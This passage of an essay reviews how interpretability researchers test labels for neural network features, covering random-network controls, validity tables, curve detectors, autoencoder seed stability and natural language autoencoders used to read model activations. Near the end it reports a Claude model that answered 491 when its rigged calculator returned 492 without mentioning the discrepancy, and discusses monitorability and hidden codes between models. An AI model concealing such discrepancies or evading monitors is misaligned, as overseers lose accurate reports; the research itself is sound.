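If people write about coffee much more often than about coffins, the label "references to coffee" could have a recall of 95% or higher and nearly perfect precision. An evaluator who wrote new texts about coffee would activate the feature every time. The close comparisons that Ma and colleagues recommend might not help either, because a sentence that resembles one about coffee is more likely to be about tea than about a funeral. To find the error, somebody has to suspect that the feature responds to spelling and try a word for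 which the two explanations give different predictions.

Another label was too narrow. A feature described as responding to "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was also active on the exposure of a photograph. Ronge and colleagues looked at a small number of features and chose examples to illustrate problems, so their cases don't show how common such problems are. Other features they tested, including one for regret and sadness, matched their labels well.

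In Karne's experiment, the features missed more content in Serbian than in reworded English, and the gap grew with depth. At layer 16 of a 62-layer model, they failed to activate on 14.8% of reworded English sentences and 21.0% of the Serbian versions. At layer 53, the figures were 7.3% and 30.1%. The difference between the two Serbian scripts was negligible at layer 16 and appeared only deeper in the network. In a manual check of some of the features, the labels were largely accurate for the examples that activated them most strongly, so inspecting those examples would not have revealed the problem.

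A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. The label may not fit the sentence exactly, since such a skier would compete in the Paralympics, but this is equally true of all four versions, so it can't explain why the feature was inactive on only one. Because the content was the same in every version, Karne could test the label without deciding exactly what it covers.

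Poor predictions do not always come from a bad label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using labels. They gave a language model 15 excerpts that activated a feature and asked it to write ten more like them. Among 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

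They then showed judges some of the texts that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with real activating excerpts and texts for unrelated features. The judges, who didn't know which were which, graded each text on a four-point scale from "indistinguishable" to "unrelated". They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real activating excerpts. People can't write a label that captures a difference they can't see. The 82 features were about 6% of the total, but the researchers had already excluded nearly four-fifths of their sample because the features were too rare or often stopped activating when the researchers shortened the excerpts.

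### One label on 101 features

A label can also predict a feature's activations accurately without distinguishing that feature from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examines 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand in two language models for an earlier project. The researchers had used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" was the label for 101 features, spread over 18 layers.

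McCann measures how much a label narrows down which feature it describes. Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5, yes-or-no questions. If n features share a label, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ n questions. The average over all the features is 2.85 remaining questions, equivalent to choosing among about seven features.

That average counts only labels with identical wording. Another 36 features had the label "plural animate nouns" and 19 had "plural inanimate nouns", so "plural nouns" would be a fair, if broad, description of at least 156. However, the most common labels in this collection are nearly all about grammatical number or gender, so labels might repeat much more or less often in a random sample of features.

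Several features can correctly share a label, since many parts of a network may respond to plural nouns. But a reader who sees "the plural nouns feature" may assume there is only one, or that any two features with this label do the same job. According to the researchers' notes, some of these features were active on plural nouns in algebra, some in scientific writing and some in several languages. Of the 70 features with such notes, 39 had qualifications like "mostly" or "except", which a list of labels leaves out.

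Detection doesn't reveal this, because two features with the same label that are active on the same test excerpts must get the same score. McCann proposes, but doesn't test, a *discrimination score*. For each feature, researchers would find neighbours, which are other features active on many of the same texts. They would collect pairs of texts, one that activates only the first feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and ask an evaluator to use the label to tell which is which. The label "plural nouns" would score about 50%, the same as guessing, if it described both features equally well.

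McCann also suggests dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share it. This would take less compute but seems too harsh, since an accurate label would lose 99% of its score if a hundred other features were also correctly given that label.

### More exact descriptions

Some of these problems come from ordinary language, and a stricter notation can reduce them. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes features with a small set of building blocks. A *symbol* matches an exact string of characters, a *lexeme* matches every form of a word, and a *field* matches anything in a category, such as colours. Labellers can put these in sequence, list them as alternatives or restrict them to a context. A feature for times followed by "p.m." is written `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`.

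These descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary ones on automatic tests and were shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two standard methods. They were also more consistent. When a language model described the same GPT-2 features from different random examples, it produced identical descriptions 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the standard methods. However, a restricted notation makes exact repetition more likely, and a description that is repeated exactly can still be wrong.

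A study with 24 AI experts tested whether people understood the descriptions. Each participant read a description and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that shouldn't. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the fourth. For 9 of 12 features, participants did at least as well with the new notation as with ordinary language. One feature responded to "expected to", but its ordinary-language description added that the phrase indicates anticipation. This led one participant to predict that a sentence that only mentioned the words "expected to" wouldn't activate the feature, but it activated the feature strongly.

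The extra words sometimes helped. One feature responded to days of the week within sentences. Participants who saw only `[:field days of the week:]` often wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature weakly. All 12 features had accurate descriptions of both kinds, so the study doesn't show whether the notation helps with features that are hard to describe.

The notation also doesn't make the concepts less fuzzy. Checking whether a text contains "p.m." takes no judgement, but `[:field musician:]` is as vague as the word "musician". Boggust and colleagues used it for a feature that responds to famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, and admit that a reader would wrongly expect "guitarist" to activate the feature strongly. Fields also became more common in deeper layers, where features are more abstract, so the notation is less exact there.

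### Deciding what fits

Any test that starts from a label requires an evaluator to decide which inputs fit it. If the evaluator is a language model, its instructions partly determine that decision. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the evaluator must count a feature as present if the text has the property in the label "or is related to the feature's concept". *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses much stricter instructions, under which the evaluator must concentrate on the words where activation is highest and must not reward a label that describes only the general topic of the sentence. A paragraph about a café that never mentions a drink might fit "coffee" under the looser instructions and fail under the stricter ones.

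The choice between a strict and a looser reading can change the results considerably. For the neuron that is active on 1,000 excerpts, the label might fit 500 excerpts on a strict reading, 450 of which activate the neuron. On a looser reading, it might fit 1,500, of which 750 activate the neuron. Precision then falls from 0.90 to 0.50 and recall rises from 0.45 to 0.75, although neither the network nor the label has changed. F1 is 0.60 on both readings, so someone who saw only F1 would not know that the evaluators had read the label differently.

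Researchers can limit the problem by publishing the instructions and scoring each label on both a strict and a loose reading. The two scores should be almost the same for "Arabic script" but could be far apart for "deceit". Even then, people who later find the label in a list of a million others will rarely know which reading it was tested on.

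## Whether people see concepts where there are none

A high score means little if the same procedure gives equally convincing labels to components that have learned nothing. Researchers can test for this by running the whole procedure, from choosing examples to writing the label, on material with no learned concepts and counting how often the judge reports a concept.

Suppose the top ten examples of a meaningless unit look coherent once in 500 times. A network with 10,000 such units would yield about 20 convincing labels. A paper that showed only those 20 would seem to give good evidence that the network had learned concepts, and readers could not tell otherwise unless they knew about the other 9,980. But if 2,000 of the 10,000 units in a trained network look coherent, chance would account for only about 20 of them. This argument depends on the rate of one in 500, which researchers have to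 measure because it varies with the judge, the number of examples and how similar the inputs are to begin with.

### The dead salmon

Neuroscience has a famous example of this problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time tested a great many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some where the signal appeared to be related to the photographs. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests will produce about 500 false alarms.

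Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that many interpretability methods have a similar weakness. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights and tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level.

A standard correction for multiple tests would probably remove those correlations. It would not help when a result is far better than guessing but no better than the same method achieves on a random network. For such cases, Méloux and colleagues propose testing each finding against an explicit alternative. Researchers run the full procedure on B random networks and count the number k that do at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is then

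p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Suppose a rater judges features from one trained network and twenty random networks, without knowing which network each feature came from. If the rater found 80% of the trained network's features interpretable, and none of the random networks reached 80%, the p-value would be 1/21, or about 0.048.

Instead of randomising all of a network's weights, researchers can randomise a single block of layers to test whether that block matters, or use a partly trained network to test whether a concept appears only late in training.

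### Random sentences and random directions

Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that a BERT neuron's apparent meaning changed with the collection of text, had already made a similar comparison with human judges in 2021. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences and decided whether at least three shared a pattern. Each set contained either randomly drawn sentences or the ones that most activated a single neuron or a random direction, which mixes all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were the most activating sentences or a random draw.

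| Source of the ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most activating for a neuron | 20 of 25 | 2 | 3 |
| Most activating for a random direction | 27 of 33 | 6 | 0 |
| Random draw | 4 of 29 | 11 | 14 |

Both annotators saw a pattern in only 14% of the random draws. But a label usually comes from one judge, and individual annotators saw a pattern in 19 of 58 judgements of random draws, about a third. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others. One recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets, and another recorded 23 in 40.

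The annotators found patterns far more often in the most activating sentences than in random draws, so they did not simply imagine them. But they found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons, probably because similar sentences lie close together in BERT's activation space. A pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that BERT uses that particular neuron for a concept.

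Some neurons did have a consistent relationship with particular words. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five bands and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one band to the next. By chance, this would happen for about 1.7% of neuron-word pairs in one collection, and almost never in all four. It happened in all four for 1.9% of pairs. Most of the words were like "can", "is" and "was", which a person looking for a topic would probably ignore.

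### Networks that have learned nothing

A random direction in BERT still belongs to a trained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, went further and removed the training. They took language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each:

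- the ordinary trained network
- a network whose weights are all random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- a similar random network that keeps the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input
- the network as it was before training began
- the trained network with noise in place of its embeddings, drawn afresh each time a token occurs

A language model then wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder and took the fuzzing test with them.

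The three versions without trained weights scored about as well as the trained network in many settings, and much better than the version with noisy input, which scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues got similar results when they trained the autoencoders on ten times as much data.

The labels help explain the scores. One feature from a random network was active on the word "small", and its label began "Adjectives describing size". Another was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. The language model labelled it as representing people or things with authority over something. A person would probably have written "the word Stark", which is accurate but describes something a network can respond to without any learning.

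To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If pᵢ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token i in its top examples, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose with depth in the trained networks, but in the random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, because entropy was also high for the version with noisy input, whose features had no consistent meaning. Only the trained networks had features that both responded to many different tokens and had labels that predicted their activations well. An average score for the whole autoencoder obscures these features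 because it also includes the ones for single words.

Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders find more in trained networks than in random ones. They did not test whether people would be misled. Someone who saw "Stark" highlighted in ten passages might well call the feature interpretable, but would probably not mistake it for a discovery about what the network had learned.

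### Random parts in the autoencoder

An apparent concept can also come from the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), separates controls that randomise the network from controls that randomise parts of the autoencoder, because they test different explanations for a high score.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. They fixed the encoder at random values in one version and the decoder in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move only a limited distance from its random starting point.

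A language model classified test passages with an accuracy of 0.90 when it used labels from a fully trained autoencoder on Google's Gemma 2 2B, and 0.88 when it used labels from the soft-frozen version. Korznikov and colleagues ran this comparison only once, so the difference of 0.02 might not recur. The results were clearly worse with a random encoder, where only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Some of the labels for the random encoder's features still looked like real concepts.

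The soft-frozen result is less damaging than it sounds. The encoder was fully trained, and it determines which passages activate a feature, which is what the labels describe. The decoder was also only partly random. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could turn by up to about 37 degrees. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, but turning one of them 37 degrees towards the other can raise this to about 0.6. The decoder could therefore learn a good deal about the directions of the network's real features, even if it could not match them exactly.

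The trained autoencoders also reconstructed the network's activations more accurately than the randomised versions in all 30 comparisons. When researchers used the single best feature to predict a property such as sentiment, the trained versions did significantly better in 21 of 30. The remaining gaps were often small, partly because these autoencoders had at least 73,728 features, and with that many, some will match almost any property by chance.

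As the opposite control, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs". They recommend that anyone who introduces a new kind of autoencoder also train the randomised versions and report the difference on each measure.

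### Colours that suggest a pattern

Highlighting in text and colour in a plot show people where to look. Ten orange words seem to belong together because they are orange, and a reader will try to work out what they share. In *Graphical inference for infovis*, Wickham, Cook and colleagues call the tendency to see patterns in random noise *apophenia*.

Colour can also hide what readers need to see. The published picture of the dead salmon showed only the places that passed the threshold before correction. According to *Go Figure* (2025), many readers misunderstood the study as a result, although its text made the point repeatedly. A second picture, made after correction, would have prevented this. The paper also recommends fading weak results instead of removing them. For a neuron, this would mean shading weak activations faintly, so that readers can see responses that don't fit the label.

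Statisticians can test whether a pattern in a plot is more than noise by hiding the plot among others made from data with no real pattern, then asking someone who hasn't seen it to pick the odd one out. Buja, Cook and colleagues modelled this test on the police line-up in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (2009). If there are m plots and the real one is no different from the rest, the chance of picking it is 1/m (*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, 2023).

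In an example from *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015), 11 of 73 people picked the real plot from a line-up of twenty, compared with the three or four expected from guessing. The paper gives a p-value of 0.0171. Treating the 73 choices as independent would give about 0.001, which is too low when everyone looks at the same twenty plots, because one unusual plot can attract many people.

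For a coloured plot, the researcher can make the other plots by shuffling the colours. Dianne Cook does this in the slides *Myth busting and apophenia in data visualisation* with a plot of cars' fuel economy and horsepower, coloured by number of cylinders. She keeps the points in place in all twelve plots but shuffles the colours in eleven of them. If viewers can't find the original, they have no good reason to trust a pattern they saw in its colours.

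If a researcher has searched for the view that separates the colours best, they have to repeat the search after each shuffle to make the comparison fair. In a space of 768 dimensions, such as BERT's, a flat boundary can almost always separate two colours perfectly if there are no more than 769 points, even if the colours are random. A researcher with 500 sentences could therefore produce two neat clusters from random colours. Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided this problem when they mapped sentences from their four collections. The collections formed separate clusters, and a simple classifier could also tell them apart. With more than 600,000 sentences, random colours would not have separated like this.

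Researchers can run similar tests on highlighted text. A judge can label the examples before seeing any activations, as Cammarata did with the curves. Researchers can also move the highlights to random words in the same passages, keeping the same number in each. If the judge writes the same label, it came from the general subject of the passages, not the highlighted words.

A full line-up would hide a set of ten passages for a real feature among nineteen similar sets from a random network. The choice of comparison matters a great deal here, because many of the random sets would show the same word highlighted ten times, and a judge might pick out the real feature because it looked *less* orderly. Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Colour Blinded by the Noise*, note that noise can produce visible patterns too, so a line-up shows only whether the real plot stands out, not whether a pattern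 is visible. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis* (2021) adds that comparison plots can be difficult to match to the real one in every respect except the one under test, and that results also depend on viewers' eyesight and the design of the plot.

Buja and colleagues suggest another exercise, named after the Rorschach inkblot test, in which analysts study plots of pure noise before they see the real data. Labellers could do the same with random sets of sentences. If they found a "pattern" in a third of these sets, they might be more sceptical of the next pattern they found.

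### Structure that comes from the input

A label for a feature in a random network can be accurate even though the network never learned the concept. If the feature is active on "Stark", it will also be active on "Stark" in new text. The dead salmon's brain, by contrast, had no real connection with the photographs, and a second scan would probably have picked out different places.

Heap and colleagues give a simple argument for how this could happen. Suppose the input x is a mixture of a few active properties z, so that x = Dz plus a little noise, where D holds one direction for each property. If a layer multiplies x by random weights W, the output is

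Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

The output is still a mixture of the same properties, with new directions WD in place of D. An autoencoder that could find the properties in the input may therefore also find them in the output. Real networks also contain steps that aren't simple multiplication. In small experiments, random networks with such steps preserved this structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

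Their version with noisy input fits this explanation. It kept all the other trained weights but represented the same word differently each time, and its scores fell almost to chance. The random networks retained nothing from training but still received consistent input, and their scores stayed high. In these tests, consistent input affected the scores more than training did.

Researchers can test the claim that a component responds to a concept by checking the label on new examples, which will show whether it fitted the first ten by luck. A random network is the wrong control for that claim. It is a control for the further claim that the network learned the concept in training, and to test this researchers need to know how much better the trained network does than the random one.

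Méloux and colleagues measured that difference with *probes*, simple models that predict a property from a layer's activations. Probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the network. Words such as "awful" reveal much of the sentiment, and a random network's activations can preserve information about those words. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks.

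In another test, they predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. When the layers after the embeddings were random, this fell to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained network's final layers did significantly better. Both networks used the trained embeddings, so the comparison measures only what the later layers add. To test whether the embeddings also contain learned information about location, researchers would have to randomise them as well.

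## Checking a label with several methods

Each of these tests can mislead in a different way, so researchers who examine the same component with several methods may catch errors that a single method would miss.

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set two requirements for comparing measurements. Different methods of measuring the same thing should agree (*convergent validity*), and measures of different things should not agree (*discriminant validity*). Mechanistic Validity, a website about standards of evidence in interpretability, applies these requirements to neural networks.

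A label such as "deception" needs to be checked with several methods and also on statements that resemble deception but aren't. Liars and sarcastic people both say things they don't believe, but only liars want their listeners to believe them. A feature that responds to every kind of insincere statement will be active on lies, and several methods may confirm this. "Deception" is still the wrong label for it, but researchers will discover that only if they also test the feature on sarcasm.

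### A table of traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske arranged their evidence in a table that crosses traits with methods. Suppose researchers collect 200 passages, some containing lies and some sarcasm. They measure each trait in two ways, by the activation of a feature with that label and by the output of a probe that they trained on other passages. Each passage then has four scores, with these correlations:

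| | Deception feature | Sarcasm feature | Deception probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm feature | 0.30 | | |
| Deception probe | 0.70 | 0.15 | |
| Sarcasm probe | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The two measures of deception have a correlation of 0.70 and the two measures of sarcasm 0.65, so the methods converge. These correlations are the highest in the table, as they should be. The correlations between different traits measured by the same method are lower (0.30 and 0.25) and may partly reflect quirks of the method. The correlations between different traits measured by different methods should be the lowest, and here they are 0.15 and 0.10.

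If the two features had a correlation of 0.80 with each other, the 0.70 correlation between the deception feature and the deception probe would no longer be good evidence for the label, because the deception feature would correlate more strongly with the sarcasm feature than with the other measure of deception. If all six correlations were about 0.70, both methods would be detecting something in the passages, but neither could distinguish lies from sarcasm.

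The choice of passages also matters. If nearly all the lies in the collection are sarcastic, the two traits should get similar scores, and the table can't separate them. Olah and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with images. A detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would have highly correlated activations on ordinary photographs. To separate them, researchers need pictures of fur without a dog.

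### What independence is worth

Agreement between methods is most valuable when they would make different mistakes. Suppose the odds that a label is right are 1 to 4 before any test, a probability of 20%. Suppose also that a right label is five times as likely as a wrong one to pass each of three tests. If the tests are independent, a label that passes all three has odds of

1/4 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 31.25

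or about 31 to 1, a probability of 97%. If all three tests reuse the same evidence, the second and third add nothing. The odds are then 1/4 × 5, or 5 to 4, which is a probability of only 56%.

Most sets of methods are somewhere in between. Suppose right labels always pass, but one wrong label in ten has a fault that every method misses, such as describing a pattern found only in the texts they all use. A wrong label then has at least a 10% chance of passing every test. However many tests a label passes, the odds that it is right can grow at most tenfold, so they can never rise above 10 to 4. Someone who tested the BERT neuron with a hundred methods, all on Quora questions, would have this problem.

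### Seven lines of evidence for curves

The best-known example of a label that researchers checked in many ways is "curve detector", applied to neurons in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, and the evidence for each could have contradicted the label instead.

| Evidence | What would have counted against "curve" | Where human judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
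| Images generated to activate the neuron | Images without curves | Saying what the images show |
| Photographs that activate it | Strong activations without curves | Sorting the photographs |
| Artificial curves | Little response to curves, or a strong response to lines and corners | Choosing what to draw |
| Rotated photographs | Activation that doesn't depend on the angle | Choosing the photographs |
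| Weights that build the neuron | Weights in some other arrangement, or strong input from unrelated neurons | Reading the arrangement, and labelling the earlier neurons |
| Later neurons that use it | Mostly unrelated uses | Labelling the later neurons |
| A circuit written by hand | Failure to reproduce the neuron's responses | Deciding what the circuit needs and how close a match is enough |

The generated images are evidence of what causes the neuron to activate, because the procedure adds something to an image only if it increases the activation. They still showed curves when the researchers rewarded variety among them. But they show only what activates the neuron most, so the researchers also needed photographs from every level of activation, and somebody had to decide what was in those photographs.

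Drawings require less judgement. The researchers could vary the orientation and curvature of a line and leave out everything else that appears in photographs. Some simple drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average on photographs. To test whether the neuron responds to any shape with an edge at the right angle, the researchers also drew sharp corners and gradually rounded them. The activation grew stronger as the shapes became rounder. This is evidence of discriminant validity, since the neuron responds more strongly to curves than to the shapes most likely to be mistaken for them. One weakness is that tiny changes in a curve sometimes changed the activation dramatically.

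For the rotation test, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one curve detector. That detector's activation gradually fell while the activation of the detector for the next orientation rose. The measurement itself doesn't require anyone to decide whether a photograph contains a curve.

The last three arguments use the network's weights. A curve detector gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. The positive weights from an early detector with the same orientation are arranged in a curve, and early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along it. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause of activation, although they did not understand many of the smaller weights. In the next layer, the neurons that use the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces. The arguments from the earlier and later layers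 both depend on labels for other neurons, so the evidence for "curve" is weaker if "early curve detector" or "spiral" is wrong.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested their explanation by building a curve detector from it. They set about 50,000 weights by hand, connecting simple edge detectors to line detectors, and line detectors to curve detectors. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did over a range of sizes and orientations, but coped less well with different colours and textures. A vague explanation could not have passed this test, because the researchers could not have worked out the weights from it. But comparing responses to drawn curves can't show whether a neuron also responds to things that aren't curves.

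These seven arguments are only partly independent. Two use the same photographs, the arguments about weights rely on labels that came partly from generated images, and the same small group interpreted nearly everything. Still, a coincidence in the photographs could not affect the results from the drawings, and a coincidence in either could not explain why the weights form a curve. Olah and colleagues concluded that curves do activate these neurons and that any other cause must be rare or weak, though they did not rule one out.

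Comparing the methods also corrected the labels. Tracing the causes of activation revealed the faint curves that Cammarata had missed when sorting. The generated images showed that the neurons also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the marks round the edge of a clock, which nobody had included in the label. The researchers had several explanations for this response but did not favour any of them.

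Four years later, Gorton (2024) found further support with another method. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained sparse autoencoders, which were not designed to look for curves, on the same network. Some of the features closely matched the known curve neurons when Gorton tested them on artificial curves. Others responded to orientations that no single neuron had covered.

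One neuron had puzzled researchers because it responded to curves at two very different angles. Gorton's autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each angle and one for both. Gorton suspected that the third was a fault of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty increased, the feature for both angles became weaker and the two single-angle features became stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the choice of penalty can affect whether a component seems to detect one thing or two.

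### Features that appear only once

Before comparing different methods, researchers can run one method twice. An autoencoder starts training from random numbers determined by a setting called the *seed*. If the features it finds are part of the network, training with a different seed should produce much the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that a feature learned by one autoencoder is often missing from another trained on the same data. They paired each feature from one autoencoder with a feature from another, choosing the pairs that made the average similarity as high as possible. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it was matched to the same feature both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two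 autoencoders with about 33,000 features each shared 42% of them on Pythia-160M. On the much larger Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared 30%.

The unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but some had excellent labels. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. The feature's partner in the other autoencoder had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and a vague label about characters within longer words. So a label that predicts activations well does not guarantee that another training run would find the feature.

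Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders and found that about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight. One possible explanation is that the network has far more real features than one autoencoder can hold, and each run finds a different selection. If each run found a random 42% of them, any one feature would be missing from all eight other runs only about 1% of the time (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013), so random omissions alone can't account for the 35%. The explanation could still hold if some features are much harder to find than others, and the features that were active least often did tend to be the ones without a match.

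Another possibility is that the autoencoders find the same region of activation space but divide it differently. In four dimensions, for example, a set of axes can be rotated so that no new axis has a similarity above 0.5 with any old one. No axis would then count as shared, even though both sets describe the same space. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites later research that supports this explanation. In that research, the unstable features contributed little to the reconstruction and lay in small regions that reappeared from seed to seed. If this explanation is right, a label for the whole region may be sound even though the labels for its separate features are partly arbitrary.

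The amount of training data also matters. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already nearly as good with 5 million, and scores for automatic labels did not consistently improve with more data, so a researcher could not have detected the 2% match rate from either measure.

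Architecture also affects the overlap. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an older autoencoder design, and earlier researchers had reported that over 90% of features recurred in smaller autoencoders of that kind. A researcher who wants to rely on one feature can therefore get better evidence from retraining the autoencoder and looking for that feature than from another study's average.

### A nearly empty table

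Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of autoencoder features rates them from "Proposed" to "Causally suggestive", the two lowest levels on its scale. Most are only "Proposed", which means somebody has found and labelled them but has little evidence that the network itself contains them. The case study is unsigned, and the taxonomy it uses dates from May 2026.

The case study includes a table like Campbell and Fiske's, which crosses two autoencoder seeds with probes and an analysis of the weights. Only the comparison between seeds has a result, "low-moderate" agreement, and the other entries are question marks. For discriminant validity, the case study recommends testing a "deception" feature on sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical statements, which researchers rarely do. The feature might instead respond to formal language with negations, or just to long sentences. The case study also says that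 most papers don't state what would count against a label, such as finding no similar feature in an autoencoder with another seed.

The verdict is severe partly because of a rule that a claim is only as strong as its weakest kind of evidence. The claim that there are no comparisons between methods is also overstated, since Gorton had already compared features with neurons whose function researchers had established in other ways. But that comparison involved curves, which are an unusually easy case, and the labels that matter most for safety are often abstract ones such as "deception".

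### Descriptions that can rebuild an activation

A newer method has a comparison built into its training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary of features with ordinary English. One language model, the verbaliser, receives all the activations of a layer at one token and writes a short description. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. The score is the *fraction of variance explained*:

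FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. Anthropic's researchers trained these autoencoders on three Claude models and reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activations, not that the description is right. Similarly, a library's shelf mark is enough to find a book without revealing anything about its plot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. They keep descriptions readable by first training both models on summaries written by Claude, and by penalising the verbaliser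 for moving too far from that style.

An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports this objection. It tested a version for Qwen2.5-7B whose initial training used summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. This version scored 0.68, and one that started from honest summaries scored 0.70. Yet a language model judged 99.3% of the first version's claims to be wrong. Most of the second version's claims were wrong too. Only 7.6% were judged correct, down from 21%, even though its reconstruction had improved.

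The reconstructor may have relied on the few details that were right. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A version trained only on the final paragraph of the honest summaries, which deals with that word, scored 0.67. The experiment used a small model and little data. Claims from Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 were right much more often (64% of the time for general themes and 24% for specific details), although its reconstruction score was lower (0.61).

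*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that developers check these autoencoders with the same score they use to train them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a better check, with a separate reconstructor that did not train alongside the verbaliser. As a baseline, it measures how similar the reconstructions are to the wrong activations. This check can expose a private code between the verbaliser and its original reconstructor, but it is less likely to expose a false description that still identifies the activations.

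### Checking the descriptions elsewhere

Anthropic's researchers relied on more than the reconstruction score. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), recommends reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming findings with independent methods.

The most persuasive example is an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Well before the answer began, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian, as if it were the user's first language. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. The autoencoder did not produce those examples, so they are strong independent evidence about where the behaviour came from, but weaker evidence for the exact wording of the descriptions, since several accounts of the model's internal state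 would fit the same faulty data.

In another case, the model had to report the result of a calculation, but the researchers had rigged its calculator to return 492 instead of 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer beforehand. The researchers then used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an answer, and found features for numbers ending in 91 that were active before the model used the calculator. They also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into changes in the model's activations, which altered its output in some cases.

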